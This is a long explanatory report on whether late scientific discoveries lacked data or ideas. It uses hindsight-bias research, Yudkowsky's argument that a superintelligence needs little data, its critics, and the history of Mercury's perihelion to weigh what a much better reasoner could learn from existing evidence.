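# Whether historical delays in discovery reflect missing data or missing ideas

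## What can be missing when a discovery comes late

Scientists sometimes have an observation on record for decades or centuries before anyone explains it. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allows, but the accepted explanation, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, came in 1915. The botanist Robert Brown watched tiny particles from pollen grains jitter in water in 1827, and physicists established in 1909 that invisible water molecules were knocking them about. The map-maker Abraham Ortelius remarked in 1596 that the Americas look as if something had torn them away from Europe and Africa, but geologists didn't come to agree that continents move until around 1968.

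When a discovery comes late, the people of the time may have lacked either data or ideas. Which of these they lacked affects what we should expect from superintelligence, meaning a machine that reasons far better than any human. Some writers read such delays as a sign that humans make poor use of their evidence, so that a much better reasoner could learn a great deal from data people already hold. That inference works only if the old data were good enough to support the discovery. If a new instrument usually ended the wait, a superintelligence in the same year would also have had to wait, or build the instrument itself.

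The delay of a discovery is the time between the recording of an observation and its accepted explanation. Its length depends heavily on the dates chosen, so a stated delay should include both. The delay for continental drift is 372 years if counted from Ortelius in 1596 to 1968, but 56 if counted from 1912, when Alfred Wegener first put forward his theory. Brown's jittering particles took 82 years to explain if the count ends with the experiments of 1909, and 78 if it ends with Einstein's theory of 1905. The end date is often the less certain of the two, because acceptance comes gradually and later writers tend to credit it to one decisive test. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, calls this the myth of the critical experiment and quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos: "the crucial experiment is seen as crucial only decades later".

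### The missing ingredients

In this report, an ingredient is anything a discovery needed. The missing ingredient is data if only a new observation or a better measurement could supply it. Someone puzzling over an odd observation may need another that nobody has made yet, such as a survey of the ocean floor. Or they may have made the right observation, but too coarsely. A telescope that locates a planet only to within a minute of arc will not reveal a drift of one second of arc.

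Researchers may also lack a concept, or the mathematics needed to work out what a hypothesis predicts. Either counts as a missing idea if someone could have arrived at it by thought alone from what was already on record.

Attention or belief can also be missing, as when a person has the right idea early and nobody listens. But a person can propose a hypothesis before anyone can confirm it, that is, before there is enough evidence to prefer it to its rivals. Such episodes therefore need careful handling, even though they look like the most damning evidence against human reasoners.

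A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. Suppose that a new theory starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against the established one. Three bits in its favor multiply the odds by eight, which still leaves them at 1 to 125. The proposer may be right about the world, and the colleagues who shrug may be right about the evidence. It takes ten bits just to bring the two theories level. A better reasoner might well have proposed the theory decades earlier and still have had to wait for most of those bits. (It might also have squeezed more bits out of the old records, by calculating more exactly what each theory predicts for them. So confirmation does not depend on new data alone.)

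### Tracing each ingredient back

A common reply to the superintelligence argument is that the discovery could not have come sooner because the groundwork, meaning the earlier concepts and mathematics it was built on, did not yet exist. This is often true of the humans involved. But groundwork itself consists of ideas, and if thought alone could have produced a missing piece of mathematics, its absence does not show that a much better reasoner would also have been late. Missing groundwork limits such a reasoner only where the groundwork rested on new observations.

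So a historian has to trace each ingredient back. The historian first lists what the discovery needed and finds the year each item first appeared in print. The latest of those years is the earliest feasible date, when someone could first have put the published pieces together. The historian then traces each idea on the list back through what it rested on, until reaching either an observation or something already available when the puzzle began.

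This example and its dates are invented. From 1700, a town almanac prints the log of the tower clock, which loses about ten seconds a day in summer compared with winter. In 1780 an astronomer explains why. The pendulum hangs on an iron rod, which lengthens as it warms, and a longer pendulum swings more slowly. The tower is about 20 degrees Celsius warmer in summer, and iron lengthens by roughly 12 parts in a million per degree, so the rod grows by 240 parts in a million. The time of a swing grows with the square root of the length, so it increases by half as much, 120 parts in a million. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the clock loses a little over ten seconds.

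| Ingredient | In print | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm iron lengthens | Before 1700 | Everyday experience of blacksmiths |
| The clock log | 1700 | Observation |
| Temperatures in the tower | 1740 | New observation, with a thermometer |
| How much iron lengthens per degree | 1760 | New measurement, with a finer gauge |
| The square-root rule for pendulums | 1770 | Reasoning from laws of motion in print before 1700 |

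The discovery was delayed 80 years, from 1700 to 1780. The earliest feasible date was 1770, so an alert contemporary could have made it ten years sooner. A better reasoner could have made it in 1760, because it could have derived the square-root rule by itself, and the last thing it needed was the measurement made that year. Its headroom, meaning how much sooner it could have made the discovery, is 20 years, and missing data account for the other 60 years of the delay.

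Suppose also that a blacksmith writes to the almanac in 1720 to suggest that a clock's pendulum rod gets longer in the heat, and everyone ignores him. He is right but can't confirm it. Readers have a rival explanation, that damp summer air clogs the works, and he offers no number that could tell the two apart, so the 60-year delay is not simply a failure to listen.

But the smith may have had good evidence earlier if the almanac also notes which hot summers were dry. Suppose the clock would run slow in about half of hot, dry summers if damp were the cause, and in all of them if heat were. Each hot, dry summer with a slow clock then doubles the odds in favor of heat, the smith's explanation, and five such summers, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 32. If the fifth came in 1725, good evidence was in print by then, and nobody needed the thermometer or the gauge. The headroom would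 then be 55 years instead of 20.

An estimate of the earliest feasible date for a discovery can therefore be too early if it omits a necessary ingredient, or too late if it overlooks a route that the actual discoverers didn't take. People who expect a great deal of superintelligence tend to stress the overlooked routes, while their critics tend to stress the forgotten ingredients. Experiments have produced evidence on why ingredients are so easy to forget.

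### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know well, such as the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the account plus a sentence giving one of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Only one ending was true, so three of these groups got a false one. All the students then estimated, based on the account, how likely each outcome had been.

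Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won, which never happened, gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. He also calculated that hearing an outcome roughly doubled its estimated odds. The ending by itself therefore counted for about one bit of evidence.

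The students also rated how relevant each sentence of the account was, on a seven-point scale. One sentence said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who were given no ending rated it 4.28 on average, those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. This may be the more troubling result for the history of science. A modern reader of an old list of unexplained observations immediately spots the one that mattered, but at the time it was listed among others that came to nothing.

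Fischhoff concedes that such shifts are not always mistakes, since a judge who has seen several very similar wars may properly revise the odds after learning how one more ended. His other two experiments avoid this objection. In one, 80 students who had read an ending had to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know the ending. In the other, 94 students had to guess how students elsewhere who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending gave guesses for that outcome 8.7 points higher than those who had not. This second task is close to deciding whether an astronomer of 1859 ought to have seen the answer.

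Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied the question with scientific results in 1977. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), all the participants read how certain experiments worked. Some then learned the results, while others considered the same results as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to give the same result. Chen and colleagues reran one of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments in 2021 with 608 people and found the bias again. *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, gives the average effect as a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the two groups' averages.

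Eliezer Yudkowsky is a prominent defender of the view that a superintelligence could manage with far less data. He knows this literature, and in an essay on Read the Sequences he warns that people undervalue how surprising scientific findings were, especially the findings they understand. "We need to make a conscious effort to be shocked enough," he writes. The advice applies to anyone who finds the explanation of an old anomaly obvious.

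Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers that deal with the bias, so its existence is not much in doubt. But Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled the studies of their day and found only a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper, with 890 people, and two failures, one of them from 2025.

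But even a modest bias could matter for a discovery that took several steps. If a discovery needed four separate insights, and each had a one-in-five chance of occurring to someone in a given decade, the chance of all four would be 1 in 625. If hindsight separately doubled the odds of each insight, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students, each chance would seem to be one in three and the chance of all four 1 in 81, nearly eight times the true figure. The experiments tested single outcomes, so this only illustrates how the error might grow.

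### What reduces it

*For Those Condemned to Study the Past* reports that telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Having them argue that things could have turned out otherwise helps more. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked some participants who knew an experiment's result to explain how it might have come out the opposite way, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, and had every participant explain an alternative outcome. They found little hindsight bias in either group and suspect that the exercise had removed it. But they had no comparison group that skipped the exercise, so the bias may have been weak to begin with. They also report a limit to this exercise, from work by Sanna and colleagues on the same Gurkha war. People who had to produce two thoughts in favor of another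 outcome came to find it more likely, while those who had to produce ten found it less likely, apparently because they took the struggle to think of ten as a sign that the outcome was far-fetched.

Some evidence suggests that people can correct for hindsight when the question is put plainly. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged an outcome in hindsight, at 58.85% on average, and then judged it as if from before the event. Their average fell to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's students, by contrast, could hardly set aside the outcome they knew. Perhaps giving the hindsight answer first made the difference between the two questions clear in this experiment.

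The practical lesson for anyone tracing a discovery is to write out the best case for the rival theories as they stood at the time, using documents from that period. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* recommends records that still show the original uncertainty, such as the messages that reached the Pearl Harbor command before the attack. It also mentions Douglas Freeman, the biographer of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, who tried to avoid knowing about later events while writing about each period, though the essay notes that he presumably knew Lee had surrendered at Appomattox.

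### Reading history backwards

Historians gave a similar warning well before psychologists did. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) attacked the habit of describing the past as progress toward the present, with heroes who advanced it and villains who resisted it. The name comes from the Whigs, an English political party whose admirers told the country's history as the steady growth of liberty. Butterfield wrote that a historian with this habit will think he has found a "root" or an "anticipation" of the twentieth century, when what he found meant something different to the people concerned. Part of the trouble is abridgement, because a short history has to leave things out and the easiest rule is to omit whatever did not lead to the present.

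Butterfield was writing mainly about politics and religion. Jardine (2003) shows in *Whigs and Stories* that historians of science took up his term in the 1970s and used it to criticize a practice he had not discussed, crediting people with concepts they did not have. One of Jardine's examples is the "Riemannian geometry" of Girolamo Saccheri, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Saccheri proved results that now belong to non-Euclidean geometry, but he was trying to show that no such geometry could exist. Dating the concept from his book would put an ingredient in print about a century too early, and might make the earliest feasible date for the discovery too early as well. Jardine thinks the purists went too far, since historians cannot explain the past without some use of modern concepts. Tracing certainly needs them, because it works backward from the answer that science later accepted.

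Butterfield's remedy was to try "to see life with the eyes of another century than our own". This requires careful criticism of the sources and questions that belong to the period. A historian would ask why sensible people in 1850 thought that continents stay put before asking who first saw that they move. It also requires taking the losing side seriously. Haughton argues that Butterfield did believe in progress and thought it came from the clash between opposing parties. In science, opponents of a correct theory may have raised the objection that led someone to make the decisive measurement, in which case a history that leaves them out omits part of how the discovery happened.

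*Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes a check on such accounts, which is that historians should say in advance what they expect missing evidence to show if it is found. This suits delays whose causes have been traced. For example, anyone who holds that nobody could have explained the tower clock before 1760 is predicting that no earlier notebook with a good figure for the expansion of iron will be found, and that nobody will find the answer in the almanac's records of dry summers.

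## The argument that a better reasoner needs far less data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, set out his low-data argument in three essays, *Einstein’s Arrogance* (2007), *Einstein’s Speed* (2008) and *That Alien Message* (2008). Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. Picking the right hypothesis out of a large number takes a definite amount of evidence, whether the person doing it reasons carefully or has a hunch.
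2. So anyone who proposes a correct and complicated theory must already hold about that much evidence.
3. Einstein proposed general relativity, his theory that gravity is a bending of space and time, when almost no observations of gravity conflicted with Newton. His evidence must have come from other things that physicists knew.
4. Even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him.
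5. A much better reasoner could therefore find the same theory from far less data.

### How many bits it takes to find a theory

Suppose that 100 million hypotheses might explain something, and that all of them start out equally likely. The odds of the right one then double with each bit of evidence:

| Bits of evidence | Chance that the right hypothesis is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
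| 10 | about 1 in 98,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in 96 |
| 27 | 57% |
| 30 | 91% |
| 34 | 99.4% |

With 100 million possible hypotheses, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to make the right one more likely than not. A test that only one wrong hypothesis in a million would pass provides 20 bits, which still leaves about 100 candidates. Yudkowsky argues that the same arithmetic applies to hunches, so a brain with only 20 bits of evidence can't single out the right answer, consciously or otherwise, except by luck.

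The table also shows that a theory worth believing needs only a little more evidence than one worth proposing. The first 27 bits give the right hypothesis slightly better than even odds, and seven more make it nearly certain. Yudkowsky uses this to defend Einstein's remark about the 1919 solar eclipse expeditions that Arthur Eddington led to test general relativity. Asked what he would do if the results went against him, Einstein answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Yudkowsky argues that if the theory took 29.3 bits to find, it would be a strange coincidence for Einstein to have had 29.5, enough to think of it but hardly enough to believe it. He thinks Einstein more likely had much more evidence than he needed to find the theory.

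If this is right, the gap between proposing a theory and confirming it should usually be small. In a comment on *Einstein's Arrogance*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists who are sure of their theories are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Suppose the evidence had narrowed the field to 1,000 theories, and 1,000 physicists each championed a different one. One of them would be right, and people would remember him for it, though he had no better grounds than the other 999. The gap could then be larger, because someone in the group would propose the right theory with about ten fewer bits of evidence than it takes to single that theory out.

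Yudkowsky accepts part of this in *Einstein’s Speed*. History records whoever got there first, he says, which makes reasoning from scanty evidence look more reliable than it is. But he doesn't think luck can explain Einstein, who was right several times in a row. Two lucky guesses at one in 1,000 each would be a one-in-a-million event. (That overstates it somewhat, because general relativity grew out of Einstein's earlier special theory, so the two successes were not independent.)

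A single machine could also make as many guesses as a whole crowd. If it can keep a million hypotheses in play, it needs only about seven bits of evidence to narrow 100 million hypotheses to a list that includes the right one, and another 20 to identify which one is right. Yudkowsky's most notorious claim depends on this difference between the evidence needed to propose a hypothesis and the evidence needed to confirm it.

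### Evidence from other laws

*Einstein's Speed* argues that Einstein got his bits of information from the other laws of physics, not from observations of gravity. Those laws have features in common. Under all of them, for example, a person shut in a room cannot tell how fast the room is moving. Einstein thought that the person should also be unable to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. He looked for the simplest law of gravity that shared such features. According to Yudkowsky, he used Mercury's orbit only as a check at the end.

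Yudkowsky then imagines an Earth where physics developed differently from 1800 onward. Physicists add a correction to Newton's theory for Mercury, then another when atomic clocks on airplanes run slightly fast. They keep adding corrections for decades, until somebody notices that one simple set of equations covers them all. People on that Earth would insist that not even a perfect reasoner could have found the equations from Mercury alone, but they would be overlooking the way Einstein reached them.

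However, the story supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky wants. Einstein needed little new data about gravity because the laws he generalized from already rested on many experiments on electricity, magnetism, light and falling bodies. Yudkowsky also advises readers to collect all the evidence they can, to rely on pure thought only where experiments are costly or dangerous, and to remember the famous cases where armchair reasoning failed.

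### The message and the apple

*That Alien Message* takes the argument much further in a short story. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern timed to reach Earth. Over a month and a half they deliver 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, the two surviving theories are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it is a cellular automaton, in which each cell changes by fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the known answer, researchers show talented students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

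Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the automaton theory. A third grid, after another ten years, contains information about how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision of the physics. By the fifth grid, almost everything looks as predicted.

Yudkowsky tells the story to show how much a clever civilization could learn from a stream of flickers. But his geniuses spend ten years on the first grid and still can't choose between their two theories. They can propose the right one, but like everyone else, they have to wait for more data to know which it is.

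In the moral of the story, Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". Critics have quoted this claim ever since. A Bayesian superintelligence gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it correctly as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky means that general relativity would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, perhaps with a lower probability than Newton's theory. He adds that the machine might guess it from the first frame, if that frame also showed how a blade of grass bends.

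He accepts that there are limits to what a reasoner can learn from data. No reasoner can expect one more bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. It can learn no more from a repetitive message than from a compressed version, and it can learn nothing about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. He complains that when people hear the word "limit", they assume it must lie near what human scientists achieve.

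### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for the limit is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 1 in 2ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match. It predicts what comes next by averaging the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

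Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program prints 01 over and over, and another prints 01 five times, then prints 1 forever. Both fit all ten digits, so their weights differ only because their lengths do. If the first is 10 bits long and the second 20 (real programs would have other lengths), the first has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the chance of 0 as the next digit would be 99.9%.

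Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. A reasoner could choose among them by favoring those that can be written as shorter programs. This preference may not be justified, because it assumes that the world is simple in that sense. A reasoner would do worse with it in a world that isn't.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. A computer has to run programs to find out which ones fit the data, and some programs run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. So a program that has printed nothing for a billion years might still match the data, and might be shorter than any known match. A computer can approach the true weights by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close it has come.

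The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters every program's length by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, and plentiful evidence outweighs the difference. But when the evidence barely distinguishes two theories, the choice of language may determine which ranks higher.

### What the apple can confirm

Newton's and Einstein's accounts of a falling apple are such a pair. Near the surface of a planet, the two theories differ by a fraction of about GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass, r is its radius and c is the speed of light. For the Earth, GM is about 4.0 × 10¹⁴ m³/s², r is 6.4 × 10⁶ m and c² is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ m²/s², so the fraction is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 7 parts in 10 billion.

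Suppose that each frame measures the apple's fall to one part in a thousand, with random and independent errors. Averaging N frames then shrinks the error by a factor of the square root of N. Reducing it from one part in a thousand to 7 parts in 10 billion, a factor of about 1.4 million, takes about 2 trillion frames. A webcam taking 30 frames a second would have to film falling apples for more than 2,000 years.

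Even with two trillion frames, the difference between the theories would be no bigger than the error in measuring it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected evidence from N frames, in bits, is N × (difference ÷ error per frame)² ÷ 1.39. Three frames would therefore provide about a trillionth of a bit, and two trillion would provide 0.7 bits. Making up for starting odds of 1 to 1,000 takes ten bits, which would require nearly 30 trillion frames.

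The webcam would do worse than these figures suggest, because errors from wind and flaws in the lens don't average out. A machine that has seen only apples must also estimate the strength of gravity from the same frames, so it couldn't separate a tiny relativistic change in that strength from the estimate itself.

Film of an apple therefore can't realistically confirm general relativity, but the calculation doesn't rule out a machine proposing the theory. A reasoner could include it among the candidates because it is simple and agrees with the frames, and Yudkowsky's claim, as worded, requires only that.

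The claim then risks being too easy to satisfy, because Solomonoff induction has every computable theory on its list before it sees any frames. The list's usefulness depends on how high general relativity ranks. If it is among the first hundred theories, the reasoner has learned something useful, because it knows which measurements would distinguish the candidates and can make them. If a billion other theories rank above it, having it on the list helps very little. Anyone who imagines the list also already knows which theory to look for, which the reasoner would not.

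### titotal's objections

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the passage at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The post takes it in a stronger sense. On this reading, three frames of an apple would lead the machine to give Newton's theory of gravity a high probability, and a single frame of an apple with one of grass would lead it to give general relativity a fairly high one. titotal allows that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the machine would invent the equations. But a monkey at a typewriter could write down equations too, and what counts is whether the machine could do anything with what it had learned.

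titotal grants that the first few images would teach the machine a lot. Two pictures of a slightly rotating apple might reveal that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and a third might reveal acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because frame 21 looks much like what the first 20 would lead anyone to expect.

A video of falling apples even seems to count against Newton's theory that all masses attract each other, because two apples fall side by side without visibly moving together. For 100-gram apples half a meter apart, the attraction is less than 3 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force several billion times greater. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a meter. (The post gives about a tenth of that because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass.) When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between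 masses in the 1790s, he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out drafts, conditions that a webcam would not record by chance.

The machine could also explain the frames more simply. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. The shortest theory that fits three frames is probably that things speed up steadily as they fall, which requires neither planets nor curved space.

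At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its two pictures are computer graphics, made with code that contains neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. A machine that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they show.

One answer from defenders of the passage is that "simple" can mean easy to calculate with or short to state, and Solomonoff induction uses only the second sense. Newton's theory is much easier to calculate with, but Einstein's equations fit on one line for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. This argument is reasonable for someone who also knows about electromagnetism and the behavior of light, as Einstein did, but much weaker for a machine that has seen three pictures.

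Another answer is that a real photograph contains more than a falling object. It has shadows, reflections and perhaps drops of water that bend the light, and studying light is one way to arrive at relativity. The camera's existence also suggests that the world's laws allow someone to build one. All this makes the three frames more informative than the apple calculation assumes. But an ordinary webcam records only three brightness values at each point, through red, green and blue filters, and these reveal little about the spectrum of the light.

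To account for the picture, a full hypothesis must state that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, as well as the laws they obey. Those details probably take far more bits than the laws do, so a reasoner that looks for the shortest total description could end up with odd laws and a simple scene.

Readers were still arguing about the passage in 2025, in the comments of the newsletter Understanding AI. One called it the prime example of Yudkowsky's habit of overrating pure intelligence. Another replied that Newton's gravity is stranger than people think, because it has to act instantly over any distance, and that this alone would lead a careful reasoner to look for alternatives. The reply is a good one, but it assumes that the reasoner already has Newton's theory, and three frames may not be enough to derive even that.

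*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply from 2023, gives a plainer example of the limit. If someone mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third from that statement. Yudkowsky would agree, since he says that data are useless for learning about anything they don't correlate with. He and his critics disagree about how much of physics correlates with a few pictures of an apple. Nobody has calculated this, and it may be too hard to do.

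### The cost of searching

Even if three frames did contain enough information, the reasoner would still have to find the theory, and it could not do so by trying every program. There are 2¹⁰⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, which is the length of about a dozen characters of text. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years, and each further bit would double the time.

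Having enough data to determine an answer doesn't guarantee having enough computing power to find it. For example, a page of encrypted English normally contains enough information to determine the key, because only one key turns it into sensible English. But if the cipher is well designed and the key is long enough, nobody can find the key by trying every possibility.

The best reply is that Einstein didn't try every possible theory either. He took roughly eight years, from 1907 to 1915, so shortcuts must exist, at least for someone who starts from the physics of 1907. Yudkowsky notes that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it. A superintelligence might well have worked out similar mathematics in advance, and a search that starts from it is far shorter than one that starts from single bits. Nobody knows how much shorter, and the low-data argument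 works only if the search is short enough even without the physics that guided Einstein.

### Whether compression could have found relativity

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues against the idea that discovery is a kind of data compression, the search for a short program that accounts for the observations. His test case is general relativity. He points out that before 1915, Newton's theory had almost no errors to correct. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found hardly any to reduce, so nothing would have pushed it toward a new theory of space and time.

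Zahavy divides discovery into three kinds of inference. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction derives the consequences of assumptions, and abduction invents an assumption that would explain something surprising. He concedes that large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, could plausibly have done Einstein's deductions if someone had given them his assumptions. They might even have noticed that the theory of electromagnetism clashed with Newton's mechanics. But he holds that they can't make the "jump" to new assumptions, as Einstein did by imagining what a falling person would feel. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds where they can act and experiment.

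Zahavy and Yudkowsky both start from the fact that Einstein had very few observations of gravity that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Yudkowsky infers that a good reasoner doesn't need many, while Zahavy infers that Einstein wasn't compressing data.

That second inference is hasty, because a small error can be strong evidence. If a planet is out of place by 20 times the measurement uncertainty, that provides nearly 290 bits of evidence against any theory that predicts it should be exactly in place, however tiny the angle. A Bayesian system would take this evidence into account, unlike one that only minimizes its average error. But the evidence doesn't distinguish between a new theory of gravity and a hidden planet that produces the same effect.

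A compressor could also look for savings across all of physics, not just in the data on gravity. Physicists of the time had very different kinds of theory for electromagnetism and gravity, and a single framework for both would be shorter. Zahavy anticipates this argument and answers that the finished theory is elegant, but the path to it led through abandoned mathematics and wrong equations. A system that chose the simplest option at each step would have added an extra planet to Newton's theory instead. This is a serious problem for any program that improves its theory a little at a time, but not for Solomonoff induction, which compares all the finished theories directly. His argument therefore shows how hard it is to search for the theory, not that more data is needed to identify it.

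His claim that LLMs are structurally incapable of the jump is a separate matter. Experiments can test it, for instance by training models only on texts from before a discovery. AI systems have also proved hard mathematical theorems, but he could count most of that as deduction, which he concedes they can do.

### When thinking has to wait for experiments

In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief, which he rejects, that intelligence alone can solve problems such as aging. He argues that cells take time to grow old, so anyone who wants to learn how they age has to wait and watch. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to find out about new particles. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, but he thinks the time needed for experiments would still determine how fast it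 advances.

Kelly's argument is stronger for biology than for fundamental physics. The laws of gravity may fit on one line, but a cell is the outcome of billions of years of accidents, and someone who knew every law of physics would still have to look inside one. His assumption that little remains to be learned from existing data is weaker. People can show that only by reexamining the data and finding nothing new.

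Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much more gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. His answer is that it depends on what else is in short supply, and he names five candidates:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machines take their own time
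- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few results to choose among them
- the complexity of some systems, which even a very powerful AI may be unable to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits
- the laws of physics themselves

Amodei expects powerful AI to get around some of these over time, for example by designing faster experiments. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which would still leave years of laboratory work.

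Amodei's evidence that more intelligence would help includes the delay in using CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, to edit genes. He notes that biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it this way. He takes the delay as a sign that someone clever enough could already make many more discoveries of this sort.

The example is less clear-cut than he makes it sound. The delay runs from 1987, when a Japanese team published an odd repeating stretch of bacterial DNA, to 2012, when researchers showed how to program the system to cut a chosen piece of DNA. In 1987 nobody knew that the repeats were related to immunity. Researchers proposed the link in 2005, after finding that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, and an experiment confirmed it in 2007. They could not have found the matches until others had sequenced enough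 viral DNA. A better reasoner might have cut many years from the delay, but it would still have had to wait for data.

Yudkowsky has not abandoned the alien story. In 2024 Frost adapted it for an animated video, and Yudkowsky reviewed the new text. But he and Nate Soares make a more modest argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that a scientist in 1850 would have had great trouble guessing many of the inventions of the next hundred years, but point out that scientists have predicted many inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them. An inventor who knows the relevant laws can work out what they permit, which is easier to believe than that a reasoner could find the laws themselves in three frames of video.

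The first machines to match human scientists may not use data more efficiently than they do, although all these writers assume that a better reasoner will. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought, a research organization, expects AI that has just caught up with human researchers to learn less than they do from the same number of examples. The AI would make up for this by thinking faster, running in many copies and drawing on what humans have written about existing methods, though no such text exists for a newly discovered technique. Such a machine might outdo human scientists while using its data less efficiently than Einstein used his.

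## Mercury's orbit, 1859 to 1915

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse, and astronomers call the point of the orbit nearest the Sun its perihelion. The perihelion moves slowly around the Sun in the same direction as the planet, so the whole ellipse turns. This motion, called the advance of the perihelion, would not occur if Mercury and the Sun were alone and Newton's law of gravity held exactly. Astronomers measure it in arcseconds per century. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,900 arcseconds wide.

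Nearly all of the advance of Mercury's perihelion has an ordinary explanation. The astronomer Gerald Clemence published the figures below in 1947, and a physics forum thread, *What is the observed precession of Mercury*, repeats them. The remainder is the observed advance minus the part explained by ordinary causes.

| Part of the advance | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Total seen from Earth | 5,599.74 |
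| Precession of the equinoxes | 5,025.64 |
| Pull of the other planets | 531.63 |
| Remainder | 42.47 |

The largest part of the shift comes from the Earth's motion, not Mercury's orbit. Astronomers measure directions from the spring equinox, which drifts because the Earth's axis swings around once in about 26,000 years. The other planets pull the ellipse around by another 532 arcseconds a century. The remainder would take three million years to turn the ellipse once.

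The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced the discrepancy on September 12, 1859, according to MacTutor's *12th September*. ThatsMaths' *Mercury’s Mercurial Orbit* (2022) reports that, excluding the precession of the equinoxes, he found that Mercury's perihelion advanced about 565 arcseconds per century and could explain all but 38 of them. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the calculation in 1882 with more observations and put the unexplained advance at 43 arcseconds per century.

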